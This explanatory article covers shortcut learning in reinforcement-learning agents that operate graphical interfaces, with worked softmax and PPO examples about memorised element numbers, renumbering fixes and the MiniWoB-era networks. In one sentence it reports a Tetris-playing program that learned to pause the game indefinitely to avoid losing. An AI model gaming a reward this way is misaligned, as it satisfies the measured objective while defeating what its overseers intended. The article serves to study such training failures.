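# Shortcut learning in reinforcement learning agents that use graphical interfaces

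## Interface agents, element identifiers and shortcuts

An interface agent is a program that observes an application's screen and clicks, types or scrolls to carry out an instruction written in ordinary language. Most current agents are built around a large language model, usually one that accepts images as well as text. Shortcut learning is a fault that can arise when such a model is trained. The model comes to rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training material, and it fails when the cue no longer accompanies that answer. Each *element* on a screen, such as a button, link, icon or text field, has a number, a name or a position. If the right element has the same number every time, an agent can get full reward by learning that number, without learning what the element does.

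### One login screen in three forms

In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents for graphical user interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's work as a loop. The agent receives an instruction and an observation, a record of what is on the screen. It issues an action, the application changes, and the agent receives a new observation. This repeats until the task ends, when a check of the outcome gives a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The agent cannot see the application's memory, its files or the state of the network, so Hu and colleagues model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice by an agent that sees evidence about the state of its world but not the state itself.

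*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop and a discussion forum, and programs that check the result of a task. If the instruction was to place an order, the program checks whether the order exists, regardless of how the agent placed it. This kind of reward records what happened but not why the agent clicked where it did.

A made-up login screen, for example, has a heading, two text fields that are already filled in, a button and a link. The agent's instruction is to log in, which takes one click.

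The agent may get the screen as an *accessibility tree*, the structured list of elements that a browser or operating system draws up for screen readers and similar aids. According to *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on desktop computers, an entry in the tree can give an element's type, its current state (a ticked checkbox, say) and its place on the screen. Agent software commonly puts a number in front of each entry:

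```
ref=1 heading "Sign in"
ref=2 textbox "Email"
ref=3 textbox "Password"
ref=4 button "Log in"
ref=5 link "Forgot password?"
```

The right reply is `click(4)`. The label "Log in" and the type "button" are *content features*, which indicate what the element is for. Text of this kind supplied by the application is the element's *element description*. The 4 is an *element identifier*, a code that names the element but need not indicate its purpose. The agent still has to answer with the identifier. *OS-Genesis* (2024) prints a prompt for agents on WebArena's sites, which requires the model to answer only with the number and never with the text of the link or button. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is convenient because picking an element becomes a choice among *n* numbered options, with no ambiguity about which "Submit" the agent meant.

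The agent can also receive the same screen as an image with numbers drawn on it. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) introduced this method for images in general. Software overlays a mark on each region, and the model refers to the region by its mark. On the login screen, the button would have a box around it with a small 4 in the corner, and the agent would again reply 4. *MAPLE* (2026) still uses numbered boxes on phone screens. The marks can also cause problems. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, instructs the agent to check that a mark belongs to the intended element and not to its neighbour. Vardanyan (2025) reports in *Building Browser Agents* that on a calendar with hundreds of small cells, the labels overlap so much that the model can no longer read the screenshot.

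In the third form, the agent sees only the screenshot and answers with coordinates, such as `click(640, 412)`. In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train an agent of this kind on Android phones. Such an agent has no element number to copy, so it must do the *grounding* itself, that is, find the element on the screen that the instruction refers to. It can still learn a shortcut if the button sits at the same spot in every training episode, because it can memorize the spot just as it could memorize a number.

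### Where identifiers come from

Developers write some identifiers themselves. They can give an element an `id` in a web page's HTML or a resource name in an Android application, and these stay with the element until somebody edits the code. Some are informative, such as `site-nav-search`, the id of the search box in an example tree in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026). Others are not, such as `i23`, the id of the heading "Total Weight (kg)" in a form whose code Vardanyan prints. These identifiers can also reach the agent, as in the tree from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, which keeps the HTML ids alongside the labels.

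The numbers on the login screen come instead from the agent's own software, which generates them each time it reads the page. Vardanyan gives a few lines of code that collect all the buttons in page order, name them `btn_0`, `btn_1` and so on, and keep a table that maps each name to the real button. When the agent answers `btn_0`, the software looks up the button and clicks it. Zhou and colleagues likewise generate their numbers while walking through the page's structure. *Spider2-V* (2024), a benchmark of data-science work on a desktop, turns the accessibility tree into a table with an index for every row, so that an agent can click `index_343`.

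Numbering elements by counting them gives the same numbers each time the page is the same, so a "Log in" button numbered 4 today will still be 4 next week if the page hasn't changed. Such repetition is more likely in training environments than in ordinary use because experimenters want every attempt to begin from the same place. Zhou and colleagues, for example, supply scripts that reset their sites to an identical starting state. An agent that practises on one login page a thousand times may therefore see the number 4 on the correct button every time.

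Then the site's owner adds a cookie notice at the top.

```
ref=1 button "Accept cookies"
ref=2 heading "Sign in"
ref=3 textbox "Email"
ref=4 textbox "Password"
ref=5 button "Log in"
ref=6 link "Forgot password?"
```

Inserting the notice raises the number of every later element by one. An agent that always chooses 4 now clicks the password field, while one that looks for the label chooses 5. If the notice were at the bottom of the page, the numbers above it would not change and both agents would choose 4. An HTML id set by the developer would stay the same in either case.

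More alarmingly, Vardanyan warns, a "Cancel" button numbered 10 could be replaced by a "Delete" button with the same number when the page redraws. His remedy attaches a version number to each reading of the page, so the agent must answer `1:10` and the software rejects the click if version 1 is out of date. This catches an agent that acts on an old reading, but it would not stop one that has learned a habit of choosing 10, because that agent would supply the current version along with the 10.

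Not all software renumbers elements when a page changes. *Region4Web* (2026) uses identifiers that the browser or its agent toolkit attaches to each element and that stay the same while a loaded page changes, so a cookie notice that appears halfway through a task leaves "Log in" with its old identifier. It is harder to say how often pages change between visits. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) rechecked 780 web tasks from a dataset about a year old and found that 96 of them (12%) no longer worked at all on the live sites. That count excludes smaller changes, such as an extra banner or menu entry, that would be enough to shift the element numbers.

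### How training works on the choice

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. For the agents discussed here, it is a model with adjustable parameters θ that assigns a probability π(a | H) to each action a, given the history H of what the agent has seen and done. The *reward* is a number the environment returns, and reinforcement learning adjusts θ to increase the expected total reward.

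*Policy gradient* methods do this by trial. The agent makes an attempt, and the method raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of actions that turned out worse. In the form that Hu and colleagues give, the direction of the adjustment is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | Hₜ) · Âₜ ]

where J is the expected reward and Âₜ, the *advantage*, is the estimate of how much better than expected the action at step t was.

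Hu and colleagues name two policy gradient methods as typical of the strongest interface agents. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares the new probability of each action with the old one and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. This limits how far a single batch of attempts can move the policy. To estimate the advantage, PPO needs a value network (*WM-R1*, 2026), a separate model that predicts future reward.

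Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value network. It runs the same task several times and scores each attempt relative to its group: Â = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Gu and colleagues use groups of eight. If two of the eight succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so every step of a successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every step of a failed one gets about −0.58. If all eight succeed, their rewards are equal and no longer change the policy.

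*Behaviour cloning* trains the policy to copy recorded demonstrations, without using a reward. For a language model, this means supervised fine-tuning on screens paired with the demonstrator's actions. Small errors compound because one wrong click leads to a screen that no demonstration covers. Hu and colleagues explain that, in the worst case, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Many agents are trained with both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues, for example, apply GRPO to a model that others had already fine-tuned on annotated recordings.

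Neither imitation learning nor reinforcement learning favours an element's label over its number. If every demonstration of the login screen ends in `click(4)`, a policy that always picks element 4 copies the demonstrations perfectly and also collects every reward.

### Shortcuts, and overfitting to what the agent sees

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its smallest example, a network learns by supervised training to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes were elsewhere,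 because it had learned their locations.

Geirhos and colleagues classify the possible rules by the data on which they work. Many rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on fresh examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule works on all three. High scores on fresh examples from the same source therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Nothing in the network's training pictures favoured shape over place, but a network's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have learned this shortcut.

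Geirhos and colleagues give a reinforcement learning example in which a program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. The reward function was defective because it rewarded behavior nobody wanted. On the login screen, the reward is sound, since the agent does log in, but the cue it used to find the button is faulty. Geirhos and colleagues treat both as shortcuts, but a better reward function would fix only the Tetris program.

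A closely related problem is observational overfitting, in which an agent overfits to properties of the observation that are irrelevant to how its world works. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with reward for moving forward, and tested them on 11 others. Maps of which pixels most influenced the policy highlighted the timer on the scoreboard, because in levels that always run the same way, the time correlates with progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the full training reward. Blacking out the scoreboard during training modestly raised average reward on the unseen levels, from 1052 to 1141 for one network design and from 1130 to 1250 for another, whose runs typically differed by about 40.

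Song and colleagues write the observation as h(f(s), g(s)), where s is the true state of the world, f extracts the features that keep their meaning in every level, g adds features that vary from level to level, and h combines the two into what the agent sees. They show, in a simple linear control problem, that a policy trained on a single level can rely on g to any degree and still be optimal in training. On the login screen, the labels and types belong to f and the numbering belongs to g.

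The comparison with Sonic's timer is imperfect because covering the timer removes nothing the agent needs, whereas an agent that answers by number needs to see the numbers. It has to choose an element by its label and then copy the number beside it.

### Three levels of test

Whether a test exposes a shortcut depends on what the test changes. Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels, using *AndroidWorld*, a benchmark that generates phone tasks from templates. A template is a task with blanks, such as creating a note with a given name and text, and filling in the blanks produces an instance.

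- **New task instances.** The agent trains on adding one contact and faces another name and number in the test. Template and application are the same.
- **New task types.** The template is new and the application familiar: the agent has practised adding songs to a queue in Spotify and must now create a playlist there.
- **Unseen applications.** The agent trains on the calendar, for instance, and the test uses the camera.

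New instances are close to what Geirhos and colleagues call fresh examples from the same source. Only the name in the contact form changes, so a "Save" button that was number 7 in training may well be number 7 in the test, and an agent that has memorised the number will then pass. New task types are a harder test, but they may still use screens where the old numbers and positions hold. Only an unseen application removes all the screens on which the agent practised.

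An agent moved to a new application loses much more than any positions it has memorised, which makes a drop in its performance hard to interpret. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) kept the AndroidWorld task templates and moved them to other applications of the same category. Thirteen agents succeeded on average in 46.0% of tasks in the original applications and 32.7% in the new ones. Success fell by a similar amount, from 45.2% to 31.4%, on newly written templates that no agent could have been tuned on, so familiarity with the old templates doesn't explain the drop. Reliance on memorised positions could cause it, but so could unfamiliar icons, longer menus or applications that are harder to use. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter has to change the suspected cue and keep the rest of the screen the same.

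## A worked example: learning the number and not the label

A task with a single click can show how reward can teach an agent a button's number. The task is made up, and its percentages are calculated, not measured. A screen has 10 elements, numbered 1 to 10, and the instruction is always "press Save". The agent clicks once and gets a reward of 1 if it hits Save and 0 otherwise. Throughout training, Save is number 7.

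The agent gives every element a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the function with which language models choose their next word. An element's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all ten elements. The score has two parts:

score = 3u · [the number is 7] + v · [the label is "Save"]

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true of the element and 0 if not. Training adjusts the weights u and v, which both start at zero. The identifier feature has a strength of 3 and the label feature has a strength of 1, to represent a network picking up one cue more readily than another. The exact value of 3 is arbitrary.

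### How the score divides

At the start every element scores 0, so the agent hits Save one time in ten. During training only Save ever gets a different score, because the element with the number 7 and the element with the label "Save" are the same. Its score is S = 3u + v. The chance of a right click, which is also the expected reward, is

p = e^S / (e^S + 9)

The derivative of p with respect to S is p(1 − p). A change in u moves S three times as far as the same change in v, so

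∂p/∂u = 3p(1 − p) and ∂p/∂v = p(1 − p)

Gradient ascent moves each weight in proportion to its derivative, which keeps u at three times v. The strength of 3 also multiplies u in the score, so the number contributes 3u = 9v and the label contributes v, a ratio of 9 to 1.

When the total score reaches 6, the number accounts for 5.4 of it and the label for 0.6. The agent then succeeds in e^6/(e^6 + 9) = 97.8% of episodes. If Save moves to number 3 and another button, such as Delete, gets number 7, Delete scores 5.4, Save scores 0.6 and the other eight elements score 0. The exponentials add up to 221.4 + 1.8 + 8 = 231.2, so the agent clicks Delete 95.8% of the time. It clicks Save 0.8% of the time, compared with 10% for an agent that has learned nothing.

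Much of the drop in performance occurs because another element now has the number 7. If the page used the numbers 11 to 20 instead, no number would draw the agent to a wrong element, and the 0.6 from the label would give the correct element a 16.8% chance of being chosen.

A simulated robot showed much the same pattern. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, used PPO to train an agent to find objects such as a fridge or a bed in homes where the walls were always red in kitchens, green in bedrooms and blue in living rooms. In homes with new layouts and the same colours, the agent succeeded in 68% of episodes. Repainting only the room that held the target cut its success rate to 30%. The agent did worst when the colour it had learned to look for appeared in a different room. Its failed searches were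 also shorter in that case, apparently because it went straight to the wrong room and stopped there.

The relative strength of the two cues determines how badly the agent does after the move. The training score does not measure this relative strength, as the following figures for a total score of 6 show.

| Strength, number : label | Split of the score | Success with Save at 7 | Success with Save at 3 |
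|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 97.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1 : 9 | 97.8% | 95.8% |

### Shuffling the numbers

Suppose instead that the agent's software assigns the ten numbers at random in every episode. Number 7 then refers to Save in one episode in ten, on average.

Take an agent whose identifier weight u is still zero. In an episode where Save has number 7, the derivative of p with respect to u is 3p(1 − p), as before. In an episode where another element has it, a higher u draws probability towards that element and away from Save. The other element's own probability is (1 − p)/9, which makes the derivative −3p(1 − p)/9. The average over episodes is

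(1/10) · 3p(1 − p) − (9/10) · 3p(1 − p)/9 = 0

This holds for any value of v, so in expectation u stays at zero while v keeps growing. A single batch can still move u if Save happens to get number 7 unusually often. But once the agent does better than chance, a small positive or negative u lowers the expected reward, so the gradient pushes u back toward zero. When the label alone has brought the score to 6, the agent finds Save 97.8% of the time under any numbering.

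Shuffling the numbers slows learning. With a fixed number, the score grows at a rate of 10p(1 − p). The number contributes nine tenths of this and the label one tenth. With shuffled numbers, only the label's contribution remains, so training needs about ten times as many steps of the same size.

Penalising large weights, a common guard against overfitting, would be no substitute. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, shrinks u and v by the same proportion and leaves the split at 9 to 1. An L1 penalty, on their absolute values, is worse. A unit of u adds three times as much to the score as a unit of v, so using u alone gives the smallest penalty for a given score. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports a matching pattern for models that predict an outcome from synthetic data. When the shortcut was correlated with concepts unknown to the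 method, L1 put all the weight on the shortcut, and L2 spread it over the shortcut and the true concepts.

### Wording, meaning and position

The label "Save" gives the agent both an exact word, which also appears in the instruction, and a meaning, which a button labeled "Keep changes" would share. Shuffling the numbers doesn't separate these two cues, because in training the button with the right meaning always has the right word on it.

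If the word "Save" and its meaning split the score of 6 in the same 9 to 1 ratio, the word contributes 5.4 and the meaning 0.6. In an application that calls the button "Keep changes", the button scores only 0.6, and the agent presses it 16.8% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If the application also has a "Save" button for something else, such as storing a payment card, that button would mislead the agent just as the moved number 7 did, and the agent would press it 95.8% of the time.

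Shuffling the numbers also makes the agent rely more on the word. With fixed numbers, the number accounted for 5.4 of the score, the word for 0.54 and the meaning for 0.06. After training with shuffled numbers, the word accounts for 5.4 and the meaning for 0.6. Because both grew tenfold, the agent is no worse at "Keep changes" than before, but it now uses the word as a shortcut instead of the number. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) discusses this effect, in which mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on another, under the name Whac-a-Mole. Li and colleagues documented it in 2023. Real data contain several shortcuts, and any set of edits covers only some of them.

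Position in the list is another cue, and shuffling only the numbers leaves it intact. If the software assigns new numbers but still lists the elements in page order, Save remains the seventh line, whatever its number. If it instead shuffles the lines and then numbers them from the top, each line's number still matches its position.

Multiple-choice questions offer some evidence on such linked cues. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on questions with reordered options. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so an option that moved also changed its letter. On PreferenceBench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way kept to the same answer in 87.2% of cases when letter and place changed together,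 but in only 62.8% when the letters alone changed and 66.9% when the order alone changed. This pattern did not hold on MT-Bench, another test of the same type, where the model was more consistent when the letters alone changed (92.2%) than when both changed, as in training (88.0%).

An experimenter can then vary the position, and after that the wording, by replacing "Save" with "Keep changes" or "Store" in some episodes. But randomisation removes only the cues that someone has thought to vary. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that many mitigation methods rely on prior knowledge of the shortcuts. The training data can't supply that knowledge. *Peel, Don't Whack* recounts from work by Lin and colleagues (2022) that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. In the Save task, if a developer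 translated every label but left the buttons in the same order, the number would be the better guide. The fixed-number episodes don't rule that out.

### Renumbering the reply as well

To shuffle numbers for a real agent, the software has to change the agent's answer along with the screen. Write σ for a renumbering, σ(s) for the screen s with the new numbers on it, and σ(a) for the click a with its number replaced in the same way. The policy should satisfy

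π(σ(a) | σ(s)) = π(a | s)

If the agent clicks 7 with probability 0.9, and σ turns 7 into 3, the agent should click 3 with probability 0.9 on the renumbered screen. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. Invariance would mean that the output stays the same when the input changes, as it does for an agent that always clicks 7 however the screen is renumbered.

van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, set out the theory behind this equation. A decision problem has a symmetry if transforming the state and the action together changes neither the reward nor the probabilities of what happens next. Such a problem has an optimal policy that satisfies the equation. Their standard example is a pole balanced on a cart, where the mirror image of a leaning pole calls for a push in the opposite direction. They built networks in which the equation holds by design,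 and these learned faster by reinforcement learning than ordinary networks on three small tasks. An ordinary language model has no such guarantee, so the training examples have to teach it the symmetry.

For element numbers the symmetry is exact, because the application never receives them. The agent's software handles each step as follows:

1. It reads the page, numbers the elements and draws a random σ.
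2. It writes the new numbers into the accessibility tree, or onto the marks in the screenshot, and passes this version to the agent.
3. It receives a reply such as `click(3)`, undoes σ and clicks the element that was originally number 7.

Recorded demonstrations for behaviour cloning need the same treatment, and the recorded answers have to be renumbered along with the screens. If a programmer renumbers only the screens, the answer to copy is always `click(7)`, even though Save's number changes from screen to screen. The agent can then match every recorded answer by always choosing number 7, and reading the labels doesn't help it.

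The history needs renumbering too. An agent's prompt often contains earlier screens, earlier clicks and the agent's own notes, such as "I will press 7 to save". Old numbers left in these notes won't match the current screen, and they can reveal the original numbering that the shuffle was meant to hide. If σ changes at every step, a past `click(2)` makes sense only beside the screen it referred to. Software that drops old screens to save space can keep one σ for the whole episode or refer to past clicks by label. The renumbering must also leave unchanged any digits that are content, such as a price of 7 dollars or the 7 key of a calculator.

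### Altered observations in PPO

The timing of the renumbering also matters. Zheng and colleagues reorder the options before the model answers. Each version of a question is a separate prompt for which the model generates new answers, and a lookup table maps the chosen letter back to the original option before scoring. The probabilities under the old and new policies are therefore computed for the same prompt.

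It would be cheaper to renumber afterwards and turn one recorded attempt into many. Behaviour cloning allows this, since a correct demonstration stays correct under any σ that also changes the answer. In PPO it causes trouble, as Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain. PPO weights each recorded action by the ratio

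π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

where π_old is the policy that collected the data and π_θ the one in training. The ratio corrects for the difference between them. Before the first update the policies are identical, and the ratio is 1. If the programmer replaces the screen s by an altered version f(s) after collection, the numerator becomes π_θ(a | f(s)). The ratio then starts at 1 only if the policy already treats both versions alike, and some alterations make it arbitrarily large.

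The Save agent with the 9 to 1 split shows how far off the ratio can be. It clicked Save at number 7 with probability 97.8%. If both the button and the click are changed to number 3, the same policy gives that click a probability of 0.8%. The ratio is then 0.008, so the example that could correct the shortcut gets less than a hundredth of its normal weight. Errors in the other direction do more damage. Suppose Save is at number 3 and the agent made a rare, failed click on element 5, which had a probability of 0.4%. If the numbers 5 and 7 are swapped, this becomes a click on number 7 with a probability of 95.8%, and the ratio is 221. PPO's clipping does not limit a ratio this high when the advantage is negative, so this one failure counts as much as 221 ordinary ones.

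A programmer could also use the altered screen in the denominator, which brings the ratio back to 1. Raileanu and colleagues reject this because the agent never drew its actions from that distribution. In *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*, Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024) trained robots with PPO on original attempts and mirrored copies, transforming the actions along with the observations. They found that dividing by the old policy's probability of the mirrored action made training unstable, because that probability could be tiny. They divided by the probability of the original action instead, π_old(a | s), as if a mirror-image policy had collected the copy. The copy keeps the original's advantage, which *Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (2025) justifies by the symmetry of rewards and dynamics.

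This is still the ratio that reached 0.008 and 221 above. *ESP* (2023), a paper on training several agents together, objects that this ratio can grow without limit. Mittal and colleagues' version works if the policy is already nearly symmetric, as a fresh network with small random weights is. When they started from larger weights, performance fell and the behaviour became less symmetric. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) also depends on a nearly symmetric start, and mixes original and transformed samples in every update to preserve the symmetry. Agents with a strong preference for number 7 need renumbering most, but they are far from symmetric, so renumbering after collection is least reliable for them.

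Raileanu and colleagues keep altered observations out of the ratio altogether. Their method maximises

J = J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V)

where J_PPO is PPO's usual objective, computed on the screens the agent saw. G_π measures how much the action probabilities differ between s and f(s), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. G_V is the squared difference between the value network's predictions for s and f(s). The constant α, 0.1 in their experiments, sets the weight of the penalties.

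They tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, training on 200 levels of each game and testing on the full range of levels. Average test scores, scaled so that plain PPO gets 100, were 131 with altered observations alone and 138 with the penalties added. The standard deviations were around 10, so this difference is modest. In three of the games, though, certain alterations did much worse than plain PPO without the penalties but matched or beat it with them.

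Their alterations, such as crops and colour changes, leave the right action unchanged, but renumbering changes it. Using G_π unmodified would be a serious mistake, because it would penalise any difference between the probability of `click(7)` before and after the shuffle, and so train the agent to click 7 whichever element has that number. The penalty has to compare π(a | s) with π(σ(a) | σ(s)). G_V can stay as it is, because renumbering doesn't change the expected reward from a screen.

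An agent that clicks at random satisfies the equation and incurs no penalty, so only the reward can teach it where to click. In Mittal and colleagues' tests, a penalty for asymmetry made the robots more symmetric but slowed their learning, and training on mirrored copies gave better returns. They point out that the penalty makes the agent act more alike in equivalent situations, regardless of which of the two actions earned more reward. But their networks started out nearly symmetric, so the result doesn't settle what to do with a language model that already favors some actions over others.

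### What reinforcement learning adds

Behaviour cloning would have produced the same shortcut, because the reward doesn't depend on why the agent clicked and so gives reinforcement learning no advantage here. Cloning increases log p instead of p, which changes the gradients to 3(1 − p) for the number and 1 − p for the label. Their ratio is still 3 to 1, so the number still contributes nine times as much to the score as the label does.

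Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning respond differently once the agent has learned the shortcut. Suppose Save then moves to number 3. In behaviour cloning, a demonstration shows the right click every time. A reinforcement learner collects its own training data, which narrow to the clicks it already makes. It has to find the right click by trial, with a 0.8% chance on each attempt, or about once in 127. The label's gradient is therefore 127 times smaller than in behaviour cloning.

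Mittal and colleagues saw such a habit in a four-legged robot that had to climb onto a box. Without mirrored copies, the policies usually learned to climb in only one direction, always leading with the same leg. A robot that started facing the other way turned around, climbed, and turned again on top. They observe that once an asymmetry arises, further training tends to magnify it. Geirhos and colleagues mention a related effect called disparity amplification, in which feedback over successive rounds strengthens a model's reliance on the majority group.

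GRPO can stall completely at this point, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal rewards. Suppose the software starts shuffling numbers only after the Save agent has formed its habit, and all eight attempts in a group share the same numbering. When Save is number 3, all eight attempts fail in 94% of groups. Averaged over all positions of Save, only about 7% of groups contain both a success and a failure. If each attempt gets its own numbering, that share rises to about 59%, because the old habit has a one-in-ten chance of being right in each attempt.

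Zheng and colleagues pool their attempts in a similar way. They compute the advantage relative to the average over all versions of a question, so answers given under an order that happens to suit the model are compared with answers under the other orders. For four options, they use four rotations, which put each option in every position once, and a full reversal, which breaks up the fixed sequence of neighbours. A second reward gives +1 to answers that match the most common choice across the versions and −1 to the rest, whether or not that choice is correct. Together, the two changes made the Llama model steadier than ordinary GRPO did on most of their tests.

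Hu and colleagues note that an agent practising in a live application can also learn to recover from its own mistakes and to cope with pop-ups and slow loading, which recorded demonstrations may never show. If a pop-up shifts the element numbers in some training episodes, the numbers become a less reliable guide to the right element, much as they would if they were shuffled. An environment that resets to an identical state each time doesn't provide this benefit.

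### What a pretrained model brings

The agent in the example starts with no prior training, whereas most interface agents start from a language model trained on a lot of text about saving, deleting and logging in. Such a model's features for what a label means are likely to be strong before it trains on screens, which puts it nearer the bottom row of the table, where moving Save lowers the success rate by only two percentage points. The model can also start with a label weight that already favors Save. If that weight gives Save a score of 3, the model finds the button 69.1% of the time before any practice, whatever the button's number.

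A head start of this kind gives only limited protection against the shortcut. Suppose we train that model with Save fixed at number 7 until the score reaches 6, with the strengths still 3 to 1. Nine tenths of the 3 points gained go to the number. This training raises success from 69.1% to 97.8% when Save is at number 7, but lowers it to 54.2% when Save is at number 3 and another button is at 7.

A pretrained model also starts with biases about labels and positions. Before training the Llama model, Zheng and colleagues tested it on the ARC-Challenge science questions, with the four options in all 24 possible orders. It was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But when it judged pairs of answers in MT-Bench, it chose the same answer in both orders in only 25.2% of cases. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, did so in 83.4%. The smaller model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge shows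 that it used the content of the options, but order and lettering could still decide its choice.

The navigation agent that learned wall colours also had a pretrained component. Hoftijzer and colleagues gave it the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, and kept the encoder frozen, so the shortcut formed in the network that PPO trained on top of it. To counter the shortcut, they randomly shifted the encoder's output along directions such as "red wall" minus "blue wall". Performance then dropped less when the target's room was repainted, but they had to name the wall colours in advance.

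## MiniWoB: agents that choose among the elements of a web page

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers built some of the first reinforcement learning agents that act on the elements of web pages. These agents were small networks that did not start from a language model. They trained on tasks whose code generates a new page for each episode, changing some parts of the page and keeping others the same. The networks differed in which of the constant parts they received as input.

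### What changes from one episode to the next

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) presented a platform on which agents do web tasks with keyboard and mouse, and trained agents on it by behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. The platform's toy tasks are called MiniWoB, for Mini World of Bits. Each task gives the agent a written instruction and a page of 160 by 210 pixels, on which it might have to press a certain button, log in or forward an email. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) added a set called MiniWoB++, with longer tasks, less literal instructions and changing layouts. The Farama Foundation now maintains a library of more than 100 such tasks.

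How much of the page changes between episodes depends on the task. In the sample instructions on the Farama Foundation's *login-user* page, only the username and password change, from "karrie" and "AU" in one episode to "vina" and "US" in another. In Liu and colleagues' multi-orderings task, the fields of a form change order, and in multi-layouts the form's whole layout changes. Their email-inbox-nl task varies the wording of the instruction and tests the agent on sentences it has not seen before.

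The page's underlying code changes less. On one page from the enter-text task, recorded in a dataset on Hugging Face, the agent must type "Agustina" and press Submit. The text field has the HTML id `tt`, and the button has the id `subbtn` and the class `secondary-action` (a label developers give to elements that should look or behave alike). The ids and class are part of the page's source, so they presumably stay the same when the name changes in the next episode.

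According to the Farama Foundation's *Observation Space*, the library also numbers the elements from 1, and each element keeps its number, called a `ref`, throughout the episode. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* gives an example from a task called click-test-2, in which the instruction is "Click button ONE", button ONE has ref 4 and button TWO has ref 5. The example program checks for that exact instruction before it acts, so the target evidently doesn't vary. If the page's code always writes ONE before TWO, an agent can earn full reward by always choosing ref 4.

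An experimenter can remove even the intended variation by fixing the random seed, which determines the page's random choices. The page should then be the same each time, except in the 25 of 128 tasks that the library marks as non-deterministic.

### What each network could see

A language model that answers `click(4)` has to generate the element's `ref` number. Three networks of this period avoided that step by scoring each element based on its attributes and surroundings. The software then uses the scores to choose which element to click. None of the three papers lists the `ref` number among the inputs.

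DOMNet, by Liu and colleagues, turns its scores into probabilities and learns by an actor-critic method, a policy gradient method with a value network. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) introduced QWeb, and *DOM-Q-NET* (Jia, Kiros and Ba, 2019) introduced the agent of the same name. Both agents use deep Q-learning. Their networks estimate Q(s, a), the total reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

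| Network | Attributes listed for an element | HTML id? | Match with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMNet | tag, classes, text, "etc." | not named | words that the element and the instruction share |
| QWeb | tag, value, name, text, id, class | yes | words that each attribute shares with each field of the instruction |
| DOM-Q-NET | tag, class, text, whether it has focus, whether the agent has already touched it | no | closest word in the instruction, by cosine similarity |

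DOMNet describes each element by four vectors joined end to end. The first encodes the element's attributes, and the second adds up the attribute vectors of all elements within 30 pixels. The third summarises the element's relatives in the page's tree, so that a checkbox's description can include the text of its label. The fourth is the sum of the word vectors for the element's words that also occur in the instruction. If an element shares no words with the instruction, its fourth vector is zero, and the network has to recognise it from the other three.

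QWeb's input includes the id `subbtn`, so it could learn to associate this id with the final click of an episode, whatever text is on the button. Its training and test pages came from the same task code, so its success rates can't show whether it learned this association.

The word matches did much of the work in QWeb. On top of the learned word vectors, Gur and colleagues computed simple overlap measures between the instruction and each attribute, such as Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both. "San Francisco" and "San Francisco Airport" have a Jaccard similarity of 2/3. The network mixes the two kinds of evidence:

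Q = (1 − σ(u)) · Q_deep + σ(u) · Q_shallow

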